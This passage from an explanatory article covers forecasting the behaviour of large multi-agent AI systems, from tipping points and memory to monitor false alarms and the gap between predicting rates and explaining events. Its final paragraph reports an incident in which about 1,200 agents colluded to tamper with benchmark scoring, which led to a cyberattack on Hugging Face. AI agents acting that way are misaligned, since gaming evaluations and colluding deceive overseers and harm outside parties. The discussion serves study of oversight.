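The measurements took about two million queries per post because some agents had up to 155 contacts. If no agent had more than ten, testing all 55 combinations would take 11,000 queries per post, and the results would cover even a network of a million such agents. The number of queries depends on the maximum number of contacts per agent, not on the number of agents, so following Drexler's advice to give each component few links would also reduce the queries needed.

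Forecasts remain fragile near a tipping point. If each extra sharing contact leads to $g$ more on average, a small error in the measured response grows by a factor of about

$$1+g+g^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

This is 2 when $g$ is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.95. Posts that only just spread or only just fail to spread are therefore the hardest to predict, even in a very large population.

### Agents that differ, remember and use tools

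All these experiments used copies of one model given the same simple task. Agents in a deployed system may have different instructions, long memories, tools and specialised roles.

Differences between agents make their behavior harder, but not impossible, to forecast. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated over 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents with different personas or areas of expertise. The agents discussed yes-or-no questions with friendly and unfriendly contacts. The researchers scored forecasts of each agent's next opinion on a scale where repeating its current opinion scores 50. A mean-field forecast, which used only the average opinion, scored 54 to 74. A forecast that took account of who was connected to whom scored 75 to 86, and it worked about as well on communities of 64 agents that mixed two newer models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

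The forecasts were better for collections of communities than for individual ones. On average, they came within about three to five percentage points of the share of communities that kept their first majority, reversed it or stayed divided. But El and colleagues do not claim that their model can predict which of these outcomes a particular community will have. When they reran a community with the same agents, connections and question, it often ended differently.

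Memory is a more serious obstacle. An agent in the naming game has 1,365 possible memory states if it remembers five meetings, and about 1.4 million if it remembers ten. An agent that keeps pages of notes has far too many to test. Researchers could group similar states together, but they would have to show that agents in the same group behave alike. Baumann and Starnini suggest gradually adding details, such as personas and past interactions, until the forecasts match full simulations.

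Specialised roles can stop errors from averaging out. In the Fermat run, the mistakes of individual workers might largely average out, but a bad decision by the lead agent could affect them all, and adding another thousand workers would not reduce its effect. Tools have a similar effect when agents share an environment, because one agent that deletes a shared file or fills a disk can affect the result more than the average behaviour of all the others. A team with these features is an example of organised complexity, however many agents it has.

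Some quantities in these systems may still be easy to forecast. If a monitor raises an average of 500 independent false alarms per run, the number will typically vary by only about 22, so an overseer can plan how many people to have ready. But the forecast would fail if one ordinary file set off the alarm whenever any agent opened it. Developers can check for this by comparing how much the number varies between runs with the variation expected from independent alarms.

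### Forecasting a rate and explaining an event

A life insurance company, to use Weaver's example, can forecast how many of its customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. An AI company might similarly find that 2% of its chemical plant reports contain a mistake about units. If the mistakes are independent and nothing else changes, about 200 of the next 10,000 reports will contain one, give or take 14. That estimate helps the company decide how many reports to check, but it doesn't explain why a particular report lists 4,200 tonnes of chlorine. To find out, an investigator would still have to read the agents' messages and find the file they used.

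A mean-field equation explains why a population settles on one word by showing which outcomes are stable. But it treats all agents in the same memory state as interchangeable, so it cannot explain why one of them changed its word at a particular meeting.

The difference matters most for rare events that agents bring about together. Passaro and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one could have forecast this from the average rate of misconduct for agents working alone, because the agents were influencing each other. To explain it, an investigator has to find out which agents proposed the plan and why others joined in, which gets harder with each added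 agent and message.
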